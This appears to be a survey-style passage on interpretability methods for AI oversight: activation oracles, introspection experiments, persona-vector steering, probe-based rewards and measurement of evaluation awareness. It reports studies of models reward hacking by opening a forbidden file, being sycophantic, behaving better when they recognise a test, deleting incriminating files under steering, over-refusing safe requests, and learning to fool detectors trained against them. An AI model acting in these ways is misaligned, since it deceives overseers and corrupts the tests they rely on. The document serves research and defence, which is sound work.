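An NLA writes whatever helps to reconstruct the activation, while an activation oracle answers a question that the researcher chooses. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the target model to do this. The copy's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, they scale one recorded activation to the length of the residual stream vector after the copy's second layer, then add it to that vector. This is the steering formula from the previous section with α set to 1.

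The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about a system prompt that shaped a conversation, for example what tone the assistant is using. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones, which requires no labels and can use any text. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

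The researchers then applied the oracles to models that had received further fine-tuning, which the oracles had not been trained on. Twenty of these models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and none of the answers, the oracles for open models answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

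Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They think such errors are harder to spot than an NLA's because the question itself suggests a plausible answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and gave confidently wrong ones when researchers pressed for specifics.

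Some of the apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, this gave an accuracy of 50%, the same as chance. But the oracle still tended to assign a higher probability to "Yes" when the model had been sycophantic, and a score based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

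Bauer and colleagues also wrote better training questions, about parts of a model's reasoning that it had not yet written down. These questions, along with activations from several layers and some smaller changes, made the oracles less vague and less likely to make things up, although the researchers call the gain in capability marginal. They also used a safeguard that needs no training, asking the oracle for the secret word ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle gave a usable answer in only 19.4% of cases.

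### Asking the model itself

The easiest way to get a description of a model's internal state is to ask the model. But its training data contain many human accounts of introspection, which it can imitate without examining its own state. To test whether models do more than imitate, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected known concepts into the activations of Claude models and then asked the models what they noticed. The results first appeared in October 2025.

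For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation that followed the request "Tell me about" the word and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. The prompt told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector about two thirds of the way through the network. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have inferred the answer from its own reply. In one such case, with the vector added in a later layer, the model first denied detecting an injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" out of context, and only then said it had detected one.

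At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Some variants trained to avoid refusals did report injections that had not happened, as did models that had been through only the first stage of training.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The injected vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they were not just making the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey also invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it would not need to claim a detection as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors needed to be much stronger to have any effect, and then led to detections in only 9 of 100 trials.

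However, the ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Lindsey cautions that whatever else the model writes about the thought, such as how it feels, may be confabulated.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment on three versions of Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts:

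| Version | Reports a thought after an injection | Reports a thought without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model claimed to detect thoughts equally often with and without an injection, so its reports were no evidence that one had occurred. The instruction-tuned model missed most injections but never reported one that hadn't happened. Removing the refusal direction, as described in the previous section, made it detect about six times as many. The rate at which it both detected an injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they report less than they could.

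To find when in training the ability arises, the researchers tested a second open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example replies, the model still could not tell whether an injection had occurred. The ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected vectors to a group of features in the later layers that favour the answer "No". An injected vector activates many earlier features, which together suppress this group and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the later group to its normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on largely separate processes, so a model can correctly detect an injection but misidentify the concept.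 The researchers also trained a single fixed vector to improve the reports, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, with no false alarms.

### Training a model to report on itself

Developers care more about whether a model lied, cheated or flattered the user than about injected words. Ordinary training rewards a model for accurate statements about the world, but seldom for accurate statements about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to change that by adding an "observer" role, alongside the user and the assistant, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. Because the role is separate, training can reward it for accuracy alone, and the assistant never sees its answers.

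The observer first learned to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and to explain traits that came from a system prompt the observer was not given, such as talking like a pirate. It then learned through reinforcement learning to reason about harder questions, including how a specific change to the prompt would change the assistant's reply. The researchers got the correct answers by sampling the assistant's replies. They also kept training the assistant to match its original outputs, so that the observer would still be describing the original model.

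They tested the observer on misbehaviour that its training had not covered, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. These are the mean AUROC scores:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
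| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The observer's lead was largest for sycophancy and for cases where irrelevant information about values shifted the model's numerical estimates. It scored slightly below the best alternative on lying under pressure. Some of the tests were small, and the one for possible cheating on code had only 40 examples. Reasoning before answering did not help the observer. After reinforcement learning, it scored 0.823 when it reasoned first, about the same as the transcript reader under the same conditions.

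### Reading the state or guessing from context

A correct description does not prove that the method read the model's internal state. An activation often contains enough information to recover much of the text that produced it. A verbaliser or an oracle could recover that text and answer from it, as any outside reader of the prompt could. Researchers call this text inversion. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it could answer from its own knowledge.

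Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities on earlier methods, including the direct forerunner of activation oracles. The tasks were factual, such as naming a country's currency. The trained forerunner answered 64% of questions correctly from the activations of Llama 3, an open Meta model, and Llama 3 also answered 64% correctly from the text alone. With a model from Mistral, text alone did better, 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. On most tasks this worked about as well as the forerunner. When the verbaliser knew facts that the target model did not, it often gave its own answer.

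A text-only baseline is therefore the minimum control, and a good test needs information that can't easily be inferred from the text. The secret words and invented people in the activation oracle experiments meet this standard because the facts were only in the model's weights. Bazzani and Mossing used facts that were implicit in the text but Qwen3-8B could not easily state, such as the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The test suits only models of about that size, since Claude Opus 4.8 could answer much better from the text.

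Changing the internal state while leaving the text alone is a stronger control, because any change in the report must then come from the activations. Concept injection and the edited NLA descriptions both do this. But a model could notice that something is odd without having specific access to its own state. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which found signs that two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters can detect such changes, cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. Macar and colleagues report that another group found injection made one Mistral model more likely to answer "Yes" even to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey saw no such effect in Claude Opus 4.1, so researchers need to repeat these control questions for each model.

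The relevant control for trained self-reports is a different model with the same training. In the introspective oversight study, two larger models learned from the observer's data to answer the same questions about Qwen3.6-27B without sharing its weights. They scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907, which suggests that the observer has access to something other models lack. However, both also scored below the transcript reader, a different model without that training, so their low scores may instead mean that the training suited them badly.

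Descriptions of internal states have so far been least useful for predicting what a model would do if its prompt were different. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor model read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim about an edited version of the prompt was true. It could consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that access to these tools did not improve the predictor's estimates compared with reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would behave in situations it has not met, in which case a more truthful description would not help.

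## Use during training

Tests of a model's outputs reveal an unwanted behavior only after training has produced it, and they rarely show which examples or rewards were responsible. Measurements of the model's internals can help developers choose training data, change what the model learns from that data, score its responses, and find the cause of a faulty checkpoint.

### Screening the training data

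A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a written description of the trait. It finds the activations associated with the trait and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

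To predict what a dataset will do to a model, Chen and colleagues compare each reply in it with the reply the model would have written to the same prompt. They average the activations over each reply and measure the difference along the persona vector v:

score = (average for the dataset's reply − average for the model's own reply) · v/‖v‖

In the earlier toy example, the sycophancy direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the dataset's reply averages (3, 1, 4) and the model's own reply averages (2, 1, 2), the difference is (1, 0, 2) and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A flattering reply that the model would have written anyway scores about 0, because training on it would change the model little. Chen and colleagues found that datasets with higher average scores moved models further towards the trait, so a developer can inspect or remove the highest-scoring examples before training.

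Screening works less well when no single example shows the trait. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model OLMo 3, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training. The paper measured sycophancy by asking factual questions, objecting to the answers and counting how often the model backed down. A language model judge marked fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 reply pairs that activated a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. The tokens that most activated this direction looked much like those that most activated a random direction.

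The cause is probably how OLMo's developers built the pairs. Most of the preferred replies come from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and most of the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Training on the pairs teaches OLMo the differences between the two models, including one that can't be seen in any single reply.

A developer can also screen training data without having a particular trait in mind. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run the preferred and rejected replies through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and test which features differ significantly between the two groups. Each such feature is a hypothesis about what the model will learn. With this method they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, makes it easier to get round a model's safeguards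 with a specially written prompt (a jailbreak).

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in 5% of the training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For broad traits, removing the tokens that carried the trait was less reliable than keeping the data and changing what the model learned from it.

### Steering during fine-tuning

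Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This can keep the model from learning the trait, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model's activations measure 1 along the sycophancy direction, and the training replies fit best when they measure 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 4, and the model stays sycophantic. If the developer adds 3 during training, the activations already measure 4, so training no longer pushes the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, the activations measure 1 again. If the developer added only 2, the weights would still learn to produce the remaining 1.

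By the same reasoning, steering away from a trait during training should make it worse, because the weights learn to compensate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a case of this in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, tends to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a single experiment, steering away from the direction for a misaligned persona raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random vector of the same size lowered it. Removing the persona direction from the activations throughout another fine-tuning run, which creates no offset for the weights to compensate for, cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4%.

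Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared preventative steering with steering after training. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. Training on unfamiliar facts tends to increase hallucination, because it can also teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With each method, Chen and Arditi steered just strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level. Steering after training cut accuracy to 37% and substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores intact.

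The method was also tried on harmless data, where MMLU scores barely changed and sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their usual levels to about zero. Steering as a precaution therefore seems to risk little loss of general ability.

In an independent test, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found weaker suppression than Chen and Arditi did. For *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, they fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the greatest steering strength, sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points across the strengths in any series. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and Chen and Arditi at all of them, which may explain part of the difference in suppression.

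Tang and colleagues also looked at refusals. Steering against hallucination made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests on HarmBench, with attack success rates falling from 61% to 22%, from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6%. However, the hallucination data had weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have undone that damage. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed between tests. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score on another fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. Each figure comes from a single run. The study doesn't settle whether preventative steering works better than steering after training, because Tang and colleagues tested steering after training on the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones.

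Steering during training may help a model learn. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the average score over five runs on a question-answering test rose from 42.5% to 48.9% as the steering strength increased from 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that the steering vector may prevent overfitting, but they do not know whether the effect holds for other models and data.

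Fel and colleagues tried preventative steering on OLMo's sycophancy problem, with moderate success, and got better results from a penalty. During preference training, a model's margin s measures how strongly it favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. The penalty multiplies the slope of s along the sycophancy direction v by the activation's component along v, then squares the result:

penalty = λ × [(slope of s along v) × (h · v)]²

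Here v has length 1 and λ sets the strength. If the slope is 0.5 and the component is 4, the penalty is 4λ. The penalty is zero when sycophancy no longer influences the margin, even if the activation still encodes sycophancy. With this penalty, the model gained almost all the benefits of preference training while its sycophancy stayed at the earlier level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and adding a prompt that explained the trait away did little better than training more gently.

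The choice of direction matters here as it does in ordinary steering. Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels did not indicate that the background was irrelevant. They then penalised reliance on the background and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Accuracy was about 90% with the difference in means as the direction and about 80% with a probe's direction.

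Developers don't always know which shortcut to penalise. A classifier trained on chest X-rays, for example, can learn to detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. When Fel and colleagues trained on 1,152 X-rays in which the drain perfectly predicted the diagnosis, accuracy on the worst group of patients was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score SAE features by how likely they were to be irrelevant cues. It identified drains, electrode leads and image borders, and some versions of the penalty built from these features matched or exceeded the balanced-data result. The test set had only 25 patients per group.

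### Internal signals as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but checking a long answer for false claims usually takes a capable model with web search. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire replaced much of that checking with probes.

In one study, researchers took long factual answers from Gemma 3 12B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable claims and label each as supported or false. They trained one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe's score was high enough, the system asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes scored the retraction or correction, and the reward multiplied that score by grades for legibility and relevance. These last two probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the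 original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so training couldn't change the activations that a given text produced.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model making fewer false claims on its own accounted for 10 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes when the model is in use. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations than it did without them.

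Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before. Its scores changed by at most 1 point on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and its score on the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini provided the labels for both the probes and the final evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

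Fel and colleagues used the same idea against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in its task. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a number puzzle and told it not to open a file containing the target number. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then scored each attempt's activations for signs of the forbidden action and subtracted up to 0.4 points of reward for each standard deviation above the group's average score. An attempt two standard deviations above average could lose 0.8 from a maximum reward of 1.

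Training with internal scores nearly eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. There the original model opened a forbidden file in 30% of episodes, the ordinarily trained one in 99%, and the models trained with internal scores in at most 0.4%. Discarding attempts that cheated, without using an internal signal, worked in only one of three runs.

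A third experiment used the internal score as the only reward for avoiding harmful answers. Harmfulness scores on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in two models. The models also refused more safe requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10% for an earlier method that reduced harm less.

Evidence from outside Goodfire is less favourable. In a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, 2026) found a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a very small Qwen model, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. A student project on such a small model is limited evidence, but it shows that an accurate probe does not necessarily make a good reward.

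### Diagnosing a faulty checkpoint

Developers can also use internal readings to find what needs repair without making them part of the training signal. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe the activations in five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker.

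One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the NLA's descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Because the idea appeared so early and persisted so strongly, they suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples. Anyone can read them and see the error, so they support the NLA's account without relying on the NLA.

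Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined a fault they call answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 would work out that the answer to a problem was 24, then repeatedly write 48. They had suspected that the model had memorised problems paired with wrong answers, and the NLA readings helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

NLAs are too slow to run on every token that a large model produces during reinforcement learning. Probes and SAEs need far less compute, so a developer could use them to monitor a whole run and apply NLAs only to the conversations that the probes or SAEs flag. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A monitor that reads only transcripts could also detect such signs.

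### Training against a detector

A model trained against a detector's score may learn to satisfy the detector while keeping the behaviour it targets. The developer could then lose a tool needed for evaluation and deployment, and some writers, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, see this as a reason to avoid such training altogether. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that simple penalties from a probe or a language-model judge mostly failed to stop a small model from exploiting a flaw in its coding tasks, though probes trained on that exploit did better.

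The task may explain part of the difference from Goodfire's results. In the number puzzle, the target was always the lowest value in a range given in the prompt, so the model could learn an honest way to earn full reward. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced reward hacking with or without a detector.

Supporters of training on internal signals answer that the outcome depends on how the score enters training. A developer can use it purely as a reward, which makes some replies more likely and others less so. Alternatively, training can adjust the activations directly to improve the score. Fel and colleagues compared the two and tested how well the original probe still worked on held-out examples:

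| Behaviour | Before training | After direct adjustment | After use as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmfulness (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The rewards in the last column include scores read from a frozen copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about equally well on the activations of the original and the trained model. Freezing the copy keeps training from changing the scorer, but the trained model can still write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. In longer runs of the harmfulness experiment, answers turned into lengthy moralising or repeated refusals, which the frozen scorer rated as harmless. Fel and colleagues say it is unclear whether their largely favourable results extend to the largest models and training runs.

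Another safeguard is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. Prasad and colleagues did this with the two probes that find false claims. On the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. But a detector kept out of the reward can still lose accuracy. When Fel and colleagues adjusted activations directly at layer 19, probes from before training lost accuracy at other layers too, from about layer 6 onwards.

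Fitting a new probe to the trained model recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 0.97–0.98 for reward hacking and 0.84–0.86 for harmfulness. This needs no new labels, because the developer can run the old labelled examples through the trained model. Because the examples are old, the recovered accuracy shows that the probe recognises old forms of the behaviour, but not necessarily new forms that training has produced.

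The most cautious option is to use internal signals only for diagnosis. In the language-switching case, the NLA readings pointed to a fault in the data that the researchers could confirm without the NLA. Even then, Fel and colleagues point out, a developer who changes rewards or training settings whenever a monitor reports a problem is indirectly selecting for models that the monitor does not flag. This effect should be much weaker than that of a training objective, which acts at every update, because a developer makes only a few such changes in a run.

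## Use in evaluation before release

Before release, a developer wants to know how a model will behave in real use but can observe it only in tests. The model may behave differently in the two settings if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a test scenario gives a model the chance to delete incriminating files, and it declines in all 100 attempts. It might also decline in a real company, or it might decline only because the scenario looks artificial, and its replies would look the same in either case.

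Models' awareness that they are being tested has already limited what developers can conclude from evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that when Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often said it recognised the tests, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations.

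Evaluators can count how often a model's transcripts state that it is in a test. With white-box methods, they can also look for awareness that the transcripts don't state, and weaken the internal signal for it to see whether behaviour changes.

### Measuring unstated awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Nine tested capabilities and seven tested alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description of the activation at each token. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers flagged a transcript if at least one description showed awareness.

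The grader had to distinguish recognising a test from describing a task. It counted a description that named the coding benchmark SWE-bench as awareness, but not one that mentioned careful analysis of code. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

To estimate a background rate, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. It flagged 2 of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. The background rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence.

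Stated awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmailing the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Researchers can't observe what a model believes, so they can't check such a description directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the measurement changed when awareness ought to change:

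- **Evaluations and real use.** Awareness should be higher in tests. The measurement was low, though not zero, on ordinary conversations with users and on conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, which can look much like alignment tests.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that did not. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. This held even where the model never mentioned a test.
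- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks support comparisons between evaluations or conditions, but they do not show that a score of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens and flag a transcript if any one is positive. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a positive grade, grading 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and grading 100 would flag about 63%.

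The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model openly stated, because the statement took up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the statement did not mention a test.

A simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that is asked afterwards can reread the whole transcript and notice clues it had not put together while acting, and its answer is useful only if it is honest. They add that linear probes might also avoid both problems.

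### Suppressing awareness

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, developers subtract directions associated with that awareness while the model runs, and repeat the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an early use of this method. Some directions came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and another saying it was talking to a user. Others were SAE features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that became more active on such tests during training.

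The main test consisted of 100 honeypot scenarios, which offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The researchers also used scenarios about sabotaging research and about financial crime:

| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
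| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest for any direction, and most directions gave between 0% and 5%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. Stated awareness fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions, so the increase was not just caused by disturbing the model. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypot scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any steering. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to behave better than Sonnet 4, though by less than its perfect scores suggest.

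Suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions more in an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model's behaviour also improved for other reasons.

The researchers also checked whether the same features matter without steering. They sampled ten replies to each honeypot prompt from the earlier checkpoint and looked at those that did not mention a test. The features predicted which of these were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly.

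Anthropic repeated the experiment before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Anthropic tested four directions at a strength of 0.1 times the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the strongest setting that kept garbled output negligible. The controls used pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

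Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and plays the user. With this steering, the rate was higher than for unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but lower than for unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Rates stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, deceiving users and sycophancy.

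Anthropic offers two interpretations. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. The other is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also consider this when handling real requests, and the unsteered tests would be accurate.

The same method can check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Subtracting the directions for awareness or refusal did not significantly change Opus 4.6's accuracy on two sets of practical biology questions, so the researchers found no evidence of sandbagging there.

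The steered model's low rate of blackmail does not show what a model unaware of the test would do. The researchers used an early form of the NLA, which the system card calls an activation oracle, to describe activations from 50 tokens per transcript. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness of the test and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common.

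### Whether steering distorts the test

Steering could undermine the test it is meant to improve. Experiments by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues showed that some models can detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. A model that noticed the interference might infer that it was in a test, which would restore the awareness the researchers were trying to remove. Even a model that did not notice might behave oddly because its activations were unusual. In one steered transcript, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, whereas unsteered models usually write out some reasoning when they misbehave. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

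The random controls make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation. They are less useful for ruling out that the model detected the vector, because in Lindsey's experiments Claude noticed concept vectors at much lower strengths than random ones. A model could therefore detect a meaningful direction and miss a random control of the same strength.

Claude rarely noticed injected thoughts unless the prompt mentioned them, which an evaluation prompt would not do. But a model may detect steering without reporting it.

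Measured awareness falls when researchers subtract the direction, which suggests that the models don't simply become suspicious of the steering. But this measurement is not independent of the steering, which alters the same activations that the NLA describes. The descriptions could stop mentioning a test because steering removed the signal they rely on, while other signs of awareness remain elsewhere in the model.

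A direction can also combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because neither its prompt pairs nor its feature labels refer to ethics, but it cannot rule this out. More realistic test prompts avoid these problems because they do not change the model's activations.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

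In a 2026 comparison of production use with similar test cases, OpenAI found that its models with high rates of metagaming, meaning reasoning about how a test works or what it rewards, respected warnings more often in production. Researchers usually run suppression experiments because they worry about the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that models behave differently in tests and in production partly because of how they interpret the test's purpose. For instance, a model might treat a warning in a test as an obstacle in a puzzle and bypass it to finish the task, but obey the same warning on a customer's system. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those with better scores tended to behave better in production.

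A high awareness score therefore does not show whether a test makes a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is. This uncertainty also weakens one defence of the suppression experiments, which holds that a model would behave more carefully if it noticed the steering, so the measured increase in misbehaviour is a minimum. That defence is valid only if awareness improves behaviour.

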